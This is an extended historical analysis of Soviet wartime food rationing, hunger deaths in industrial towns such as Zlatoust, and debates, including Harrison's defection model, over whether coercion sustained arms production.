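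People supplemented their rations by growing potatoes and vegetables. *Soviet Russia* estimates that in 1943 the area planted with potatoes was almost 30 percent larger than in the same territory in 1938, and the area planted with vegetables more than 80 percent larger. Workers' gardens and the plants' own farms contributed to this growth, and a foreman could not easily withhold potatoes that a worker had grown in his or her own garden. An American food official who visited in autumn 1944 found people living on black bread, boiled potatoes and cabbage.

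Peasants could sell their own produce at collective farm markets, but prices there had risen so much that the markets mainly helped people with savings or something to barter, and young conscripts living in barracks usually had neither.

People stole food from the shops and canteens that supplied everyone else. Until November 1943 canteens kept the prewar rules for how much meat and fat to use, which gave cooks an opportunity to steal. Shop staff gave short weight and replaced meat with egg powder. Because printers lacked patterned paper, they printed many ration cards on writing paper or even newsprint. Card offices sometimes issued one person more than one card.

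Officials received special lunches graded by letter, packages of dry food and cards for suppers. Many also registered themselves and their families at canteens meant for other groups, sometimes at several at once. Orlov concludes that this hidden redistribution moved more food than the official privileges did.

Some of the food diverted from workers' stocks went to the needy rather than the powerful. In *Life and Death on Stalin's Home Front*, Goldman (2021) describes local organizations that took this food for starving children and evacuees. She thinks this kept some of the most vulnerable people alive. It also weakened the link between work and food that the ration categories had created.

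### Need or usefulness

According to Hessler's (2016) review of *Hunger and War*, Goldman and Filtzer argue that the ration categories mainly reflected how much energy people used. Some of the norms fit this account. Coal miners at the face had the highest ration norms, workers in dangerous chemical jobs received special food, and the government made extra provision for pregnant women and nursing mothers.

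Other norms are hard to explain by physical need. A lathe operator who made shells was entitled to 200 grams more bread than one who made plows, though the work was much the same. The category created for war industry in February 1942 also included scientists and technicians, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *End of Rationing*. Thompson noted that children over 12 without jobs got less sugar and butter than younger children, although teenagers generally need more food. Smelaya could get a kilogram of bread because she worked in a foundry.

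Hessler, summarizing a study of diaries from the Leningrad blockade, notes that workers kept the right to a larger ration even when their factories had stopped and they were saving their strength like everyone else. The difference no longer had a physical justification, and the diarists came to believe that the ration categories created social classes.

An adult could not live for long on a dependant's ration of 1,000 calories a day without other food. So for someone with no garden, savings or working relative, the choice between a job and a dependant's card was closer to a threat than to an ordinary incentive.

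### Extra meals and bread cuts

Workers who met or exceeded their output norms could get a second hot meal. From June 1943, miners in the Kuzbass who met their norms received a cold breakfast of bread, lard and sugar, with extra meat, fat and groats at lunch. The quantities Orlov lists come to roughly 700 to 1,050 calories a day, a large reward for a hungry person. In logging, peat cutting and fishing, output also affected the basic ration.

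An order of October 1942 let plant directors give productive workers first choice of scarce goods and more vegetables, eggs and milk from their plants' farms. That autumn managers also gained the right to cut the rations of people who worked badly. Some plants in Omsk re-registered ration cards twice a month and took 200 grams of bread a day from anyone who had broken labor discipline. Between the start of November and 10 December 1942, managers at 17 Omsk plants cut the bread ration of 1,280 people in this way.

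These cuts were punishments, and they are the clearest evidence that the state used hunger to make people work. A lack of food cannot explain them. Taking 200 grams of bread a day from each of 1,280 workers would have saved 256 kilograms, enough for the bread rations of only 320 defense workers.

Workers sentenced to corrective labor for absence also lost bread. If officials applied this rule consistently, the courts took bread from far more people than the managers in Omsk did.

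In April 1943 Bochkov, the chief prosecutor, told Molotov that cutting workers' bread rations worked far better than taking them to court. He was better placed than most to compare the two, and he was admitting that much of his own prosecutors' work achieved little. But he was also arguing for his plan to leave punishment to plant directors, and Khatanzeiskaia gives no figures from his note to support the comparison.

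Bochkov's judgment is still plausible. Courts were slow, and the fine came out of wages that bought little beyond the ration. A manager could cut a worker's bread within two weeks, without a judge or the police. But absence in the ammunition plants was still high in mid-1943, more than half a year after managers gained this power. Bread cuts were also of little use against runaways. A worker who left lost his ration at that plant, but a manager who hired him illegally could presumably get him another card.

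### When hungry workers missed their norms

Some workers missed shifts or fell short of their norms because they were already starving. For them, the vicious circle that Haynes describes could set in quickly. A worker who needed 3,000 calories a day and got 2,400 would lose about two kilograms of body fat in a month. If weakness then made him fall short of his output norm, he would lose any second hot meal he was getting. If he also missed a shift and the manager took away 200 grams of bread, or 400 calories, his daily shortfall would grow from 600 to 1,000 calories, not counting the lost meal.

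Cutting the bread ration might bring back a healthy worker who had stayed away to dig his garden or trade at the market, but a worker too weak to stand at a lathe could not respond and would produce even less on a smaller ration. Managers who wanted output therefore had to tell weakness from idleness, with little time and often no doctor to ask. As supplies improved, partly because of Lend-Lease, plants provided more second meals and special diets for people with starvation disease. These diets gave more food to people who were producing less, instead of cutting their bread.

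### Whether the food policy was effective

Goldman concludes that, overall, state food policy "proved remarkably effective" at organizing scarce resources and winning popular support. She points out that bread riots helped bring down the tsar in 1917, whereas the Second World War brought no mass protests or food riots, even though hunger was worse and more widespread. She also argues that workers were hungrier than earlier historians had recognized.

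Historians disagree about how much credit the state deserves for feeding civilians. Goldman cites William Moskoff, who wrote that the state's strategy was to make civilians rely on themselves, and U. G. Cherniavskii, who stressed that it remained the largest provider of food in the towns. They can both be right, since Goldman writes in her 2021 account that state stocks supplied most of the calories people ate but could not meet basic human needs. People had to find the rest themselves, though plants, unions and party bodies helped organize the gardens and farms. Hessler notes that Goldman favors state structures over people's own initiative even when discussing gardens and markets.

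The absence of riots is weak evidence that the food policy worked. The Soviet police state was much stronger than the tsar's in 1917, and Haynes counts more than 40,000 wartime death sentences by secret police courts. People also had good reason to fear a German victory, since German planners expected tens of millions of Soviet citizens to starve. But Goldman and Filtzer report that ordinary people protested against officials' privileges, not rationing itself, which suggests that many accepted rationing in principle.

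The system also failed by its own standards. Orlov reports that planned goods never reached Eastern Siberia in full, and that in the summer of 1942 eleven districts in the Tatar republic were behind in supplying workers' bread. But no method of distribution could have fed everyone properly on half the grain. The state got bread to tens of millions of people at prices they could afford, and the plants kept running. The policy deserves much of Goldman's praise as a way to supply the arms industry, but it served dependants much less well, and they had the deepest bread cuts in 1943.

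Regular bread rations probably contributed more to production than the threat of cutting them. Most workers depended on the basic ration every day, while a cut could raise output only among those still strong enough to work harder.

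## Hunger deaths in the factory towns

During the war, people starved to death in industrial towns that the German army never reached. A survey of wartime famines on the economics site VoxEU estimates that at least a million people died of famine on unoccupied Soviet territory, mostly in besieged Leningrad. Deaths elsewhere were harder to see because they came slowly and were spread across many towns. Goldman writes that after Stalingrad the Red Army grew stronger while the civilians who supplied it grew weaker.

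### Filtzer's study of the death registers

Most of what historians know about these deaths comes from a chapter by Donald Filtzer in *Hunger and War*. He used regional death registers to compare the number and causes of deaths in each year from 1941 to 1944 with those in 1940. According to Hessler, Filtzer found that the people who died early in the war were very different from those who died later.

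From late 1941 through 1942, evacuation, hunger, measles and typhus together raised deaths among the elderly, the sick and, most steeply, infants. Raisa Smelaya, the young foundry worker in Kazakhstan, was evacuated with her mother's sisters and several other children. Goldman and Filtzer quote her telling an interviewer that all the other children died.

In 1943 and 1944 the additional deaths were mainly among men aged 30 to 59, who died of starvation, often combined with tuberculosis. Hunger lowers resistance to tuberculosis, and tuberculosis makes patients waste away, so two doctors might have recorded different causes for the same death. Filtzer treats the two as one "starvation-tuberculosis complex", so his results do not depend on which cause the doctor chose. In both years this complex was the main cause of deaths above the 1940 level in every home-front region he studied except Moscow.

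Grouping the two causes could overstate the effect of hunger, since tuberculosis also spreads in crowded barracks among people who have enough to eat. The overstatement seems to have been small in Zlatoust, a steel and arms town in the Urals. *Population of Zlatoust in the Years of the Great Patriotic War* (Zhuravleva and Miroshnichenko, 2020) reports that tuberculosis killed 2.6 people per 1,000 a year before the war and 3.25 in 1942 and 1943. The total death rate rose by more than 22 per 1,000 between 1941 and 1943, so recorded tuberculosis accounts for only about 3 percent of the increase.

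### Why total death rates hide the famine

The usual death rate divides all deaths by the whole population. Before the war, small children accounted for a large share of deaths in Soviet towns. When births fell, there were fewer infants to die, so this rate could fall even if adults were dying at a higher rate than before. In the Novosibirsk region, for example, the overall death rate was already falling in 1943, and infant mortality fell the most.

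The Zlatoust figures show how large this effect can be. The last column is a rough estimate of deaths among people over the age of one. It is based on the assumption that one newborn in five died within a year, roughly the prewar rate in Russia. For 1942 and 1943, the lower figure is based on the assumption that one in three died.

| | Births | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 people | Deaths over age one, estimated |
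|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2,616 | 1,531 | 14.7 | 1,000 |
| 1942 | 2,671 | 3,587 | 30.5 | 2,700–3,050 |
| 1943 | 1,540 | 4,272 | 37.3 | 3,750–3,950 |
| 1944 | 1,029 | 1,152 | 10.0 | 950 |

Total deaths in Zlatoust in 1943 were 2.8 times the 1941 figure, while deaths among people over the age of one were almost four times as high. In 1944, total deaths were 25 percent lower than in 1941, but deaths over age one were only about 6 percent lower. A historian who looked only at total deaths would conclude that the town was healthier in 1944 than before the evacuated factories arrived.

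Even the corrected figure for 1944 looks too low. That February, a quarter of the workers at one Zlatoust plant were in the early stages of starvation disease. In the first five months of 1945, the town recorded only 207 deaths, an annual rate of 4.3 per 1,000. That rate is hard to believe for a crowded industrial town with widespread tuberculosis, so the registers for the last part of the war are probably incomplete.

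If the death rate had stayed at its 1941 level, about 4,400 fewer people would have died in Zlatoust in 1942 and 1943, nearly 4 percent of the town's population. VoxEU puts famine deaths at about 5 percent of the population in Greece and 3 percent in Bengal. The Zlatoust figure includes deaths from epidemics, but so do most counts of famine deaths. VoxEU's estimate for unoccupied Soviet territory leaves less than half a million deaths outside Leningrad. Either that estimate is too low, or Zlatoust was much worse than most Soviet towns.

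### Why adults died after the hungriest year

Grain consumption collapsed in 1942, but deaths among working men peaked in 1943 and 1944. The most likely explanation is that healthy adults can survive for a long time on too little food by using up their fat and muscle.

In January 1943 a press report, N.Z. Press Association's *Food in Russia*, cited an estimate by Soviet doctors that most civilians had lost an average of about 15 pounds (7 kilograms) in the past year. Someone who weighed 70 kilograms before the war could survive that loss. People usually die of starvation after losing around 40 percent of their weight, or 28 kilograms for someone of that size, though an infection often kills them sooner. A 70-kilogram man who lost one or two kilograms a month from January 1942 would have lost 28 kilograms between the spring of 1943 and the spring of 1944.

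This calculation is crude, because weight loss slows as the body shrinks, and people with gardens could regain some weight in the autumn. But it shows that a delay of a year or two is to be expected. It also explains why a modest bread cut in late 1943 was more dangerous than a similar cut would have been in 1941.

Grain remained scarce in 1943–44, and millers could do little to get more flour from it. *Soviet Russia* estimates that they were already turning nearly 90 percent of bread grain into flour before the war, so coarser milling could add only 7 or 8 percent. In early 1944, food other than bread gave workers at two Zlatoust enterprises an average of 170 to 300 calories a day. With 650 to 750 grams of bread, their daily total would have been between 1,500 and 1,800 calories.

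Cold and bad housing meant that people needed more food. In June 1942 an inspector found that about 2,800 of the workers and family members who had come to Zlatoust with a plant from Tula were living in damp barracks with leaking roofs. Eleven of the 18 town apartments he visited were unfit to live in. Tsarev, a worker whom the plant honored for his output, lived with his family in a windowless former barn.

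Average calories alone do not explain who starved. VoxEU reports that consumption in Japan fell to 1,900 calories a head in 1944 without famine deaths. But people there had eaten only about 2,000 before the war with the United States, so their diet had changed much less than the Soviet diet, and most of them had milder winters than people in the Urals.

### Why men in the best-fed jobs died

Alexopoulos (2018), in a review of *Hunger and War*, points out that the ration norms accounted for age and type of work but not body size. By a standard modern formula, a 70-kilogram man doing heavy work needs about 3,200 calories a day, while a 55-kilogram woman in the same job needs about 2,400. A defense worker's full ration of roughly 2,400 calories would have maintained the woman's weight but left the man about 800 calories short every day. Doctors in Leningrad also noticed that men died sooner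 than women and in far greater numbers.

By 1944, according to a passage Alexopoulos quotes, male defense workers, "the country's best-fed civilians, were beginning to die of starvation". Their larger rations did not make up for longer hours and heavier work. In March 1943 Ivan Bednov, the Chelyabinsk ammunition worker who complained about the canteen, also wrote of "dugouts of death" where five to seven sick people died each day. If he was right and the deaths continued at that rate, about 2,000 people would have died there in a year. Goldman, who quotes his letter, argues that starvation in such towns resembled that in Leningrad, though on a smaller scale.

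These men may already have been ill, which could explain part of the rise in their death rate. A discussion of Filtzer's tables on the Axis History Forum, begun by TheMarcksPlan (2020), includes a reply that the army had taken the healthy men from the Urals and that many evacuees from Leningrad arrived half-starved. If the army takes half the men in an age group and leaves all the sick ones behind, the death rate among the remaining men doubles even if the number of deaths stays the same.

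The timing counts against this as the main explanation. Haynes's *The USSR Home Front and World War II* lists 31.8 million call-ups during the war, almost half of them before the end of May 1942. Removing healthy men should have raised the death rate sharply that year, but deaths among middle-aged men peaked later. Most evacuees who arrived from Leningrad close to death would also have died soon afterwards. And the army had left many men in arms plants because of their skills, not because they were unfit.

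### Nutritional dystrophy

Soviet doctors called starvation disease "nutritional dystrophy". In another chapter of *Hunger and War*, the historian Rebecca Manley traces how the diagnosis developed in besieged Leningrad. Epidemics had accompanied earlier Russian famines, but Leningrad had no major ones, so doctors could observe the effects of hunger separately from those of epidemic disease. The city's chief pathologist called the siege "an experiment, formulated by life itself". Doctors studied how starvation affected hormones, metabolism and personality, and began to regard it as a single illness with distinct stages.

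The medical term "dystrophy" also let officials discuss starvation, which remained a politically sensitive subject. A factory doctor could tell a director that the plant had 40 cases of dystrophy without saying that it was starving its workers. Hessler notes that people in Leningrad came to use the related word *distrofik*, meaning someone emaciated by hunger, with more contempt than pity.

Factory doctors elsewhere had little experience of starvation and often recognized it too late. Filtzer, quoted in TheMarcksPlan, writes that until at least the end of 1943 they tended to mistake signs of advanced starvation for early symptoms. These signs included a slow heartbeat, a low body temperature and being unable to stand. The doctors put such patients on lighter work or sent them home to bed, when they needed food. Many workers did not know why they felt weak and never asked for help.

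A diagnosis of dystrophy could get a worker more food once the plant took it seriously. Health posts in Zlatoust began to look for people with dystrophy in each workshop and move them to a better diet. Factories opened sanatoriums and rest homes where workers could stay and eat while still working their shifts. This helped factories keep their workforce, but a starving person might still have to work.

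Filtzer (2017), in *Factory Medicine in the Soviet Defense Industry During World War II*, finds that the government also tried to reduce sickness absence by pressing doctors not to issue sick notes. The policy backfired and absence did not fall, probably in part because people who kept working while ill became sicker and needed more time off later.

### Epidemics and public health

In many famines, infectious diseases kill more people than starvation does. Conditions in the Soviet factory towns allowed such diseases to spread. Workers in Zlatoust's temporary housing had as little as 0.6 square meters of floor space each at the start of 1942, and many had lice, which spread typhus. The town had outbreaks of typhus, typhoid, dysentery and measles during the war.

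Local officials responded by inspecting workers for lice, disinfecting their clothes and dormitories, checking drinking water and vaccinating people. Between 1941 and March 1945 the number of bathhouses in Zlatoust rose from 6 to 29, and the number of disinfection chambers from 7 to 36. Hospital beds increased from 400 to 1,005 by the end of 1943. Many of these services worked badly. Bathhouses often closed for lack of water or fuel, and in 1944 doctors filled only 80 of the town's 260 medical posts.

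Haynes concludes that epidemics were largely contained in the country as a whole. Canteens also handed out 4.3 billion doses of vitamins in 1944, almost 12 million a day, which must have reduced scurvy among people living on bread and potatoes. Nobody can say how many lives these measures saved, but an uncontrolled typhus epidemic among exhausted people sleeping on three-tier bunks could easily have killed more than hunger did.

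Public health measures could do much less for people who were starving. Zhuravleva and Miroshnichenko credit better health care for the fall in Zlatoust's death rate in 1944, but food was improving too. At many of the town's plants, workers' diets rose from 2,000 calories a day in 1943 to 3,000 by the end of the war. Filtzer finds that sickness absence in the defense industry began to fall only when hunger eased towards the end of 1944. This suggests that food did more than medicine for working adults, while disease control probably mattered more for children.

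According to VoxEU, most civilians survived because of Allied food, a huge increase in potato growing and good harvests. The claim about good harvests is hard to reconcile with the collapse of the grain crop in 1942, unless it means only that the country avoided a drought.

### Whether hunger bought output or cost it

Sickness rates among defense workers were twice as high as before the war. TheMarcksPlan reads one of the book's charts as showing that starvation caused up to 40 percent of all lost working days at a tank plant in Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals. In Zlatoust, the share of workers off work with dystrophy in February 1944 was 1 percent at two plants, about 3 percent at Factory 259 and 3.5 percent at a construction organization.

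These figures leave out people who were weak but still at work. Such workers made up a quarter of the workforce at Factory 259. If each did a quarter less work than a healthy person, the plant would have lost about 6 percent of its labor, twice as much as it lost to sick leave for dystrophy. The reduction of a quarter is only a guess, but weakness at work could easily have reduced output more than absence did.

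Deaths caused a longer-lasting loss. Many of the men aged 30 to 59 had years of experience that a 15-year-old fresh from trade school lacked, and they could have trained the teenagers.

Giving weak workers extra food would probably have gained enough labor to justify it. In a plant of 10,000 people with the same rates of illness as Factory 259, about 2,800 would have been off work with dystrophy or in its early stages. Giving each of them an extra 1,000 calories a day would have taken about 1.4 tons of bread daily. If that had restored them to full strength, the plant would have gained the equivalent of about 925 workers. Feeding 925 newcomers at 2,400 calories each would have taken slightly less, 1.1 tons a day, but they would also have needed beds and training, and by 1943 the labor draft could not supply enough people anyway.

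The country did not have enough food to do this everywhere. For a while, the government could get more work out of people than their food would support because their bodies made up part of the shortfall by burning fat and muscle. Seven kilograms of body weight contain roughly 50,000 calories, or about 5 percent of what an adult needs in a year. That is similar to the share of calories that Allied grain and fats supplied in 1943–44. This reserve helped keep the arms plants running in 1942, when shells were urgently needed. The weight loss later led to sickness, slower work and the deaths of experienced men.

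Sending food to the army and moving people into war work therefore probably raised output in 1942, but the resulting hunger probably held it back in 1943 and 1944. Production continued nonetheless. Soviet industry made more tanks and aircraft in 1944 than in 1942, and Zlatoust alone supplied 41,800 aircraft cannon during the war. None of this shows that hunger made people work harder, and the same workers would have produced more if they had been better fed.

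### How long it could have lasted

TheMarcksPlan argues that large-scale production might have broken down if food supply per head had fallen by another 10 percent. A worker living on 2,400 calories would have lost almost another kilogram of body weight a month, and many men who survived until late 1944 might have died before food supplies improved. But a gradual decline in production seems more likely than a sudden collapse, because the government would probably have cut other people's food before it let the tank plants stop, and most industrial workers by then were women, who could live longer on the same rations.

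The plants could not have gone on indefinitely as they were in early 1944, even without another cut. A quarter of Factory 259's workers were in the early stages of starvation, and if they had become unable to work, the plant could not have counted on the labor draft to replace them. The plant avoided this because food supplies improved as the army retook farmland and more Allied food arrived.

The improvement did not last, and famine killed about 900,000 people across the Soviet Union in 1946–47, according to estimates cited by VoxEU. In *Famine in Chelyabinsk*, Bazanov (2024) publishes the record of a 1947 meeting where city officials again discussed how to fight dystrophy.

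## Whether Soviet output depended on coercion

Soviet arms plants kept producing while their workers went hungry and the state threatened to imprison those who left. The threats may have made this production possible or only coincided with it. In *‘Every Log a Blow to the Enemy!’*, an article on women in wartime logging, Markwick (2023) calls the balance between coercion and popular support a pivotal question in the study of Stalinism.

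Coercion may have been necessary, helpful or incidental to Soviet war output. It was necessary if the country could not have armed itself without it. It was helpful if it raised output, though a smaller output might have been enough. It was incidental if the state coerced people but output was due to other causes.

The pessimistic argument about present-day societies holds only if coercion was necessary. If it was only helpful, a society without it would produce less but might still survive. Nobody can observe how 1942 would have gone without the labor decrees, so the evidence has to come from economic models, the timing of events and comparisons with other cases.

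### Harrison's model of 1942

Harrison thinks the Soviet economy should have collapsed in 1942, as Russia's did in the First World War and Italy's and Japan's did in the Second when stronger enemies attacked them in earnest. To explain why it did not, he asks when it is in individuals' interest to keep working for the war.

In Harrison's model, each citizen chooses between serving the war effort and serving their own interests. People who serve the war effort obey orders, accept their rations and leave state property alone, while people who defect skip work, jump queues and steal. Harrison calls the first group "mice" and the second "rats", but he does not think the mice are better people, since everyone makes whichever choice benefits them more.

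The payoff to serving is a person's share of the benefits of defending the country. It falls as more people defect, because defectors produce less and steal some of what others produce, which makes defeat more likely. If everyone defects, the payoff to serving is zero.

People can gain from defecting in two ways. They can steal food and supplies in the hope of surviving until victory. The first thieves find plenty, but as their number grows, there is less to take and a greater risk of punishment. People can also seize land or machinery in the hope that a victorious enemy will let them keep it. The expected gain from this rises as defeat becomes more likely. Defecting is therefore attractive when few people do it, unattractive when a moderate number do, and attractive again when nearly everyone does.

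The payoffs to serving and defecting are equal at two levels of defection. The lower level is stable because if a few more people defect, serving becomes the better choice and the number falls back. Harrison calls the higher level the point of collapse. Beyond it, defecting is the better choice, so people keep defecting until nobody serves and the country loses the war.

By 1942 the invasion had pushed these two levels closer together. The loss of so much wealth had reduced what people gained by serving, while disorder and the danger of defeat had increased what they gained by defecting. Harrison argues that even a small further loss could have made the stable level disappear.

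Many people prepared for defeat. In mid-October 1941, with German troops close to Moscow, crowds in the city rioted and looted, wrongly believing that Stalin had left. Some collective farmers secretly agreed how to divide up the fields when the Germans came. Thieves looted trains carrying arms-plant machinery east.

The government tried to hide how badly the war was going. It executed people for spreading defeatist rumors, some of which may have been true, and closed Moscow and Leningrad to refugees who could have described the defeats. It also left civilians in danger in Leningrad and Stalingrad by delaying their evacuation. Harrison recounts that police in besieged Leningrad spent 21 months looking for whoever wrote leaflets urging residents to open the city to the Germans. They ruled out more than 100,000 people before finding the writer, a steelworker called Sergei Luzhkov.

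In Harrison's account, three leaders helped to prevent a collapse. Stalin made defecting less attractive by threatening deserters and collaborators with death, and Hitler did so by offering ethnic Russians almost nothing. Roosevelt made serving more attractive by sending aid.

### An invented example

This example illustrates the model with invented numbers, not Soviet data. If n is the share of people who defect, the payoff is 10 − 10n for serving and 12 − 30n + 24n² for defecting.

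When nobody defects, the payoff is 10 for serving and 12 for defecting, so some people defect. The two payoffs are equal when 24n² − 20n + 2 = 0, where n is the share of people who defect, so n is about 0.12 or 0.72. The war effort is stable when 12 percent of people defect, and it collapses only if something pushes the share above 72 percent.

Suppose an invasion lowers the payoff to serving to 7 − 7n. The stable share of defectors rises to 33 percent, and the point of collapse falls to 63 percent. If the payoff drops to 6 − 6n, the two points merge at 50 percent. Defecting then has the higher payoff at every other level, so the share of defectors climbs to half, and any further push sends it to 100 percent.

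| Situation | Payoff to serving | Payoff to defecting | Stable share | Point of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 10 − 10n | 12 − 30n + 24n² | 12% | 72% |
| After heavy losses | 7 − 7n | 12 − 30n + 24n² | 33% | 63% |
| After further losses | 6 − 6n | 12 − 30n + 24n² | Merged at 50% | Merged at 50% |
| Further losses, with a penalty of 1 | 6 − 6n | 11 − 30n + 24n² | 30% | 70% |
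| Further losses, with aid worth 1 | 7 − 6n | 12 − 30n + 24n² | 30% | 70% |

A penalty that takes 1 from the defector's payoff restores a stable share of 30 percent. Aid that adds 1 to the payoff from serving has the same effect, because only the difference between the payoffs affects people's choices. But at the stable share, everyone gets about 5.2 with aid and only 4.2 with the penalty.

The same penalty would have mattered much less before the invasion. It would have helped output by reducing defection from 12 to 5 percent, but the war effort was far from collapse even without it. Whether a punishment is necessary or only helpful can therefore change from year to year.

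The penalty of 1 is an average over everyone who defects. If the police catch one defector in six, roughly the rate for workers who left the Uralmash plant in 1942, the penalty for each person caught has to be 6. Punishment is also hardest to carry out when it is most needed. Harrison assumes that the risk of punishment falls again once defectors greatly outnumber the people who serve.

The model explains how coercion could have been necessary in 1942 but does not prove that it was. Harrison says nobody can measure how close the economy was to collapse, though he has no doubt that it was close. The model also leaves out workers who ran away from one plant but went on making weapons at another. If many offenders did this, the war effort was in less danger than the number of offenses suggests.

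### Threats, pay and effort

Threats can take fewer resources than rewards because, as Harrison (2001) points out in *Are command economies unstable?*, a state has to provide a reward every time the offer of one works, but never has to carry out a punishment that deters everyone.

Yet the Soviet state always offered rewards as well, even in labor camps. Harrison explains that penalties have limits, since poor people cannot pay large fines and society may not accept extreme punishments for slack work. Officials could count what a plant produced, at some expense, but could not see how hard people were trying, so fear of a tribunal might keep workers at their machines without making them work well.

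Miller and Smith (2015), in *In the shadow of the Gulag*, argue that the camps contributed to the economy mainly by frightening people outside them. Their model, which covers Stalin's rule in general, asks what wage a free worker must receive to keep working properly. In the simplest version, where nobody ever leaves prison, the answer is:

w = p + e + re/q

Here p is the value of life in prison, e is the effort the job takes, r is how heavily people discount the future, and q is the chance of getting caught shirking in each period. If p is 1, e is 2, r is 0.1 and q is 0.2, the wage has to be 4 to prevent shirking. If harsher prison conditions lower p to −1, a wage of 2 is enough. If p stays at 1 but the police are half as likely to catch shirkers, q falls to 0.1 and the wage has to rise to 5.

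A good argument that coercion helped is that the state could put the money it saved on wages into investment or weapons, even if the prisoners produced nothing. The argument fits the war years less well, because shortages had already pushed wages and rations close to subsistence, and sometimes below it. Any further saving would have made workers too weak to work. The police also failed to find most runaways, which weakened the threat of punishment. Miller and Smith themselves attribute the enormous scale of random imprisonment to Stalin's political insecurity rather than to economic needs.

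### Allied aid

Harrison estimates that Allied aid added about 5 percent to Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. The war took 61 percent of GDP in 1942, leaving resources equal to 44 percent of GDP, including the aid, for consumption and investment. Without the aid, the same military spending would have left only 39 percent, a cut of about 11 percent. The same calculation for 1943 gives a cut of about 20 percent.

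Many civilians were already close to starvation, so losses of that size could have killed many more or forced the government to shrink the army. The aid also included equipment that Soviet industry could not easily supply, such as radios, field telephones and a million miles of telephone cable. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the country, recalled Stalin telling him several times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without Allied aid.

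Allied aid helps to explain why the Soviet economy later recovered, but not the first surge in arms production, which began within months of the invasion, when little aid had arrived. Harrison calculates that, after allowing for the labor that aid released, the share of the working population serving in or supplying the army fell from 52 percent in 1942 to 42 percent in 1943. He thinks the war effort of 1942 could not have continued for more than a few months without the victories and extra aid that followed. If he is right, coercion alone could not have sustained Soviet war production, though it may have been necessary.

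### Mass production

Output per worker in the specialized arms plants more than doubled between 1940 and 1942, and by 1944 value added per worker was three times its 1940 level.

These gains owed much to the standard, interchangeable parts that the government had forced arms plants to adopt in the 1930s. Before then, engineers with craft habits kept making small improvements to approved designs, which stopped production and meant that a pin from one factory might not fit a socket from another. During the war, the plants produced fewer models in longer runs than German plants did, and by 1943 the average weapon cost three-fifths of what it had in 1940.

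Some of the increase came from compulsory overtime, which could lengthen a worker's day by up to 38 percent. If the day grew by the full 38 percent, a doubling of output per worker would mean a rise of about 45 percent in output per hour, still a large gain. Harrison's figures for the hours needed to make each weapon confirm that plants were saving labor.

German arms plants achieved a similar gain in efficiency somewhat later, so the gain did not require Soviet labor law. Germany is an imperfect comparison because it also used millions of forced laborers, but new tooling and long production runs save labor whether or not workers are free to leave.

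Output per worker rose in the arms plants but fell in the rest of the economy, so the state needed more people to produce each ton of coal or grain. Mass production therefore reduced the number of workers the government had to find for tank factories, but not for the mines and farms that supplied them.

### Loyalty and popular support

German policy gave most Soviet citizens strong reasons to want a Soviet victory. Hitler planned to enslave or kill much of the population, and he was determined to offer Russian peasants no concessions. But the occupiers let some collective farms break up in the North Caucasus, and Harrison writes that this encouraged collaboration. A less brutal occupation might have won over many more people, and Stalin would then have needed harsher threats or more aid to hold the country together.

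The Soviet government also encouraged national feeling. Włodzimierz Brus, a Polish refugee, was making gloves for soldiers at a clothing factory in Saratov in January 1943 when the factory received orders to make epaulettes, because Stalin had decided to restore the tsarist army's badges of rank. Brus was shocked, because to him that army stood for Russian rule over Poland, but he told Harrison that his Russian co-workers were delighted and worked with new enthusiasm. This is one man's memory of one factory, but it describes extra effort that was not caused by threats.

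In a passage that Sheila Fitzpatrick quotes in Australian Book Review, Goldman and Filtzer write that the achievements on the home front would have been impossible "without the support of the vast majority of people". Haynes replies that most workers in every warring country supported their government's war effort, and that even the Nazi regime kept a popular base until the end. He accepts that most Soviet workers probably supported the war too, but denies that this meant they endorsed Stalin's rule.

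If support existed everywhere, it cannot by itself explain why the Soviet economy held together when others collapsed, but it could still have been indispensable, as ammunition was to the armies on both sides. Haynes's reply is a good argument against treating support as proof that people approved of the regime, but it does not show that the Soviet Union could have managed without support.

The weak enforcement that Kragh describes better supports Goldman and Filtzer. The police could not find most runaways, so they could not have stopped most workers from leaving at once. This does not prove that a vast majority supported the war, since some workers stayed for bread or because they had nowhere to go. But coercion itself depended on support, in that penalties work only while enough people are willing to report, arrest and replace those who leave.

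### The collapse of 1917

Russia fought the First World War with a less tightly controlled economy than the Soviet Union had in 1941–45. The tsar's government took young men and horses from the villages, and factories that had made cloth and metal goods switched to arms. Peasants had less to buy with their money, so they sold less grain and ate more of it themselves. The towns went hungry, the economy disintegrated, and revolution followed. This happened even though Germany had sent only a small part of its forces east and the Allies were sending aid.

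Harrison finds the same process in other warring countries with many small peasant farms, including Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire. Peasants decided how much food to keep, and the towns and the army got what was left. Rationing and fixed grain prices typically made the shortages somewhat worse.

Collective farming gave the state first claim on the harvest. According to the historian Nikolai Simonov, whom Harrison cites, Soviet leaders pursued industrialization and collective farming partly because they feared another collapse like that of the First World War.

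Many people died of hunger in towns such as Zlatoust, so Harrison's claim that there was no urban famine outside Leningrad in the Second World War is too strong. But the supply of bread to the factories and the army did not break down, even though the country had lost more than half of its grain.

This comparison is the best evidence that some coercion was necessary, but it covers only two wars, and much else had changed between them. By 1941 the country had more heavy industry and a government that could run a rationing system, and it faced a far more murderous enemy. Collectivization had also damaged farming, since peasants slaughtered their livestock and afterwards had little reason to work hard for the state.

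The Soviet government probably needed to take grain by force in 1942 because it lacked productive farms and enough goods to sell to farmers, and it had no time to create either. A country with both might have fed its towns without force. The Soviet need for force was partly a result of what the government had done to the countryside ten years earlier.

### Coercion in the Red Army

*Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025) has the most detailed measurements of how Soviet wartime coercion changed people's behavior, though it covers soldiers. The NKVD placed counterintelligence officers in army divisions. These officers could punish deserters without trial and commanded blocking companies that stopped soldiers from fleeing to the rear.

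Lyall and Zhukov used the service records of 25,079 officers to count how many were in each of 1,048 divisions each month of the war. The average division had ten a month. They combined these counts with 8.5 million soldiers' records to work out what share of each division's monthly losses were men killed, missing, captured or deserting. Their statistical model allowed for differences between divisions, battles and months, and for the soldiers' age, ethnicity and home towns.

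When the number of NKVD officers in a division doubled, the share of losses recorded as missing fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the share killed rose by 0.5 points. The share of soldiers who won medals for bravery fell by 0.3 points. Lyall and Zhukov conclude that coercion stopped reluctant soldiers from fleeing but discouraged keen ones from doing more than their orders required.

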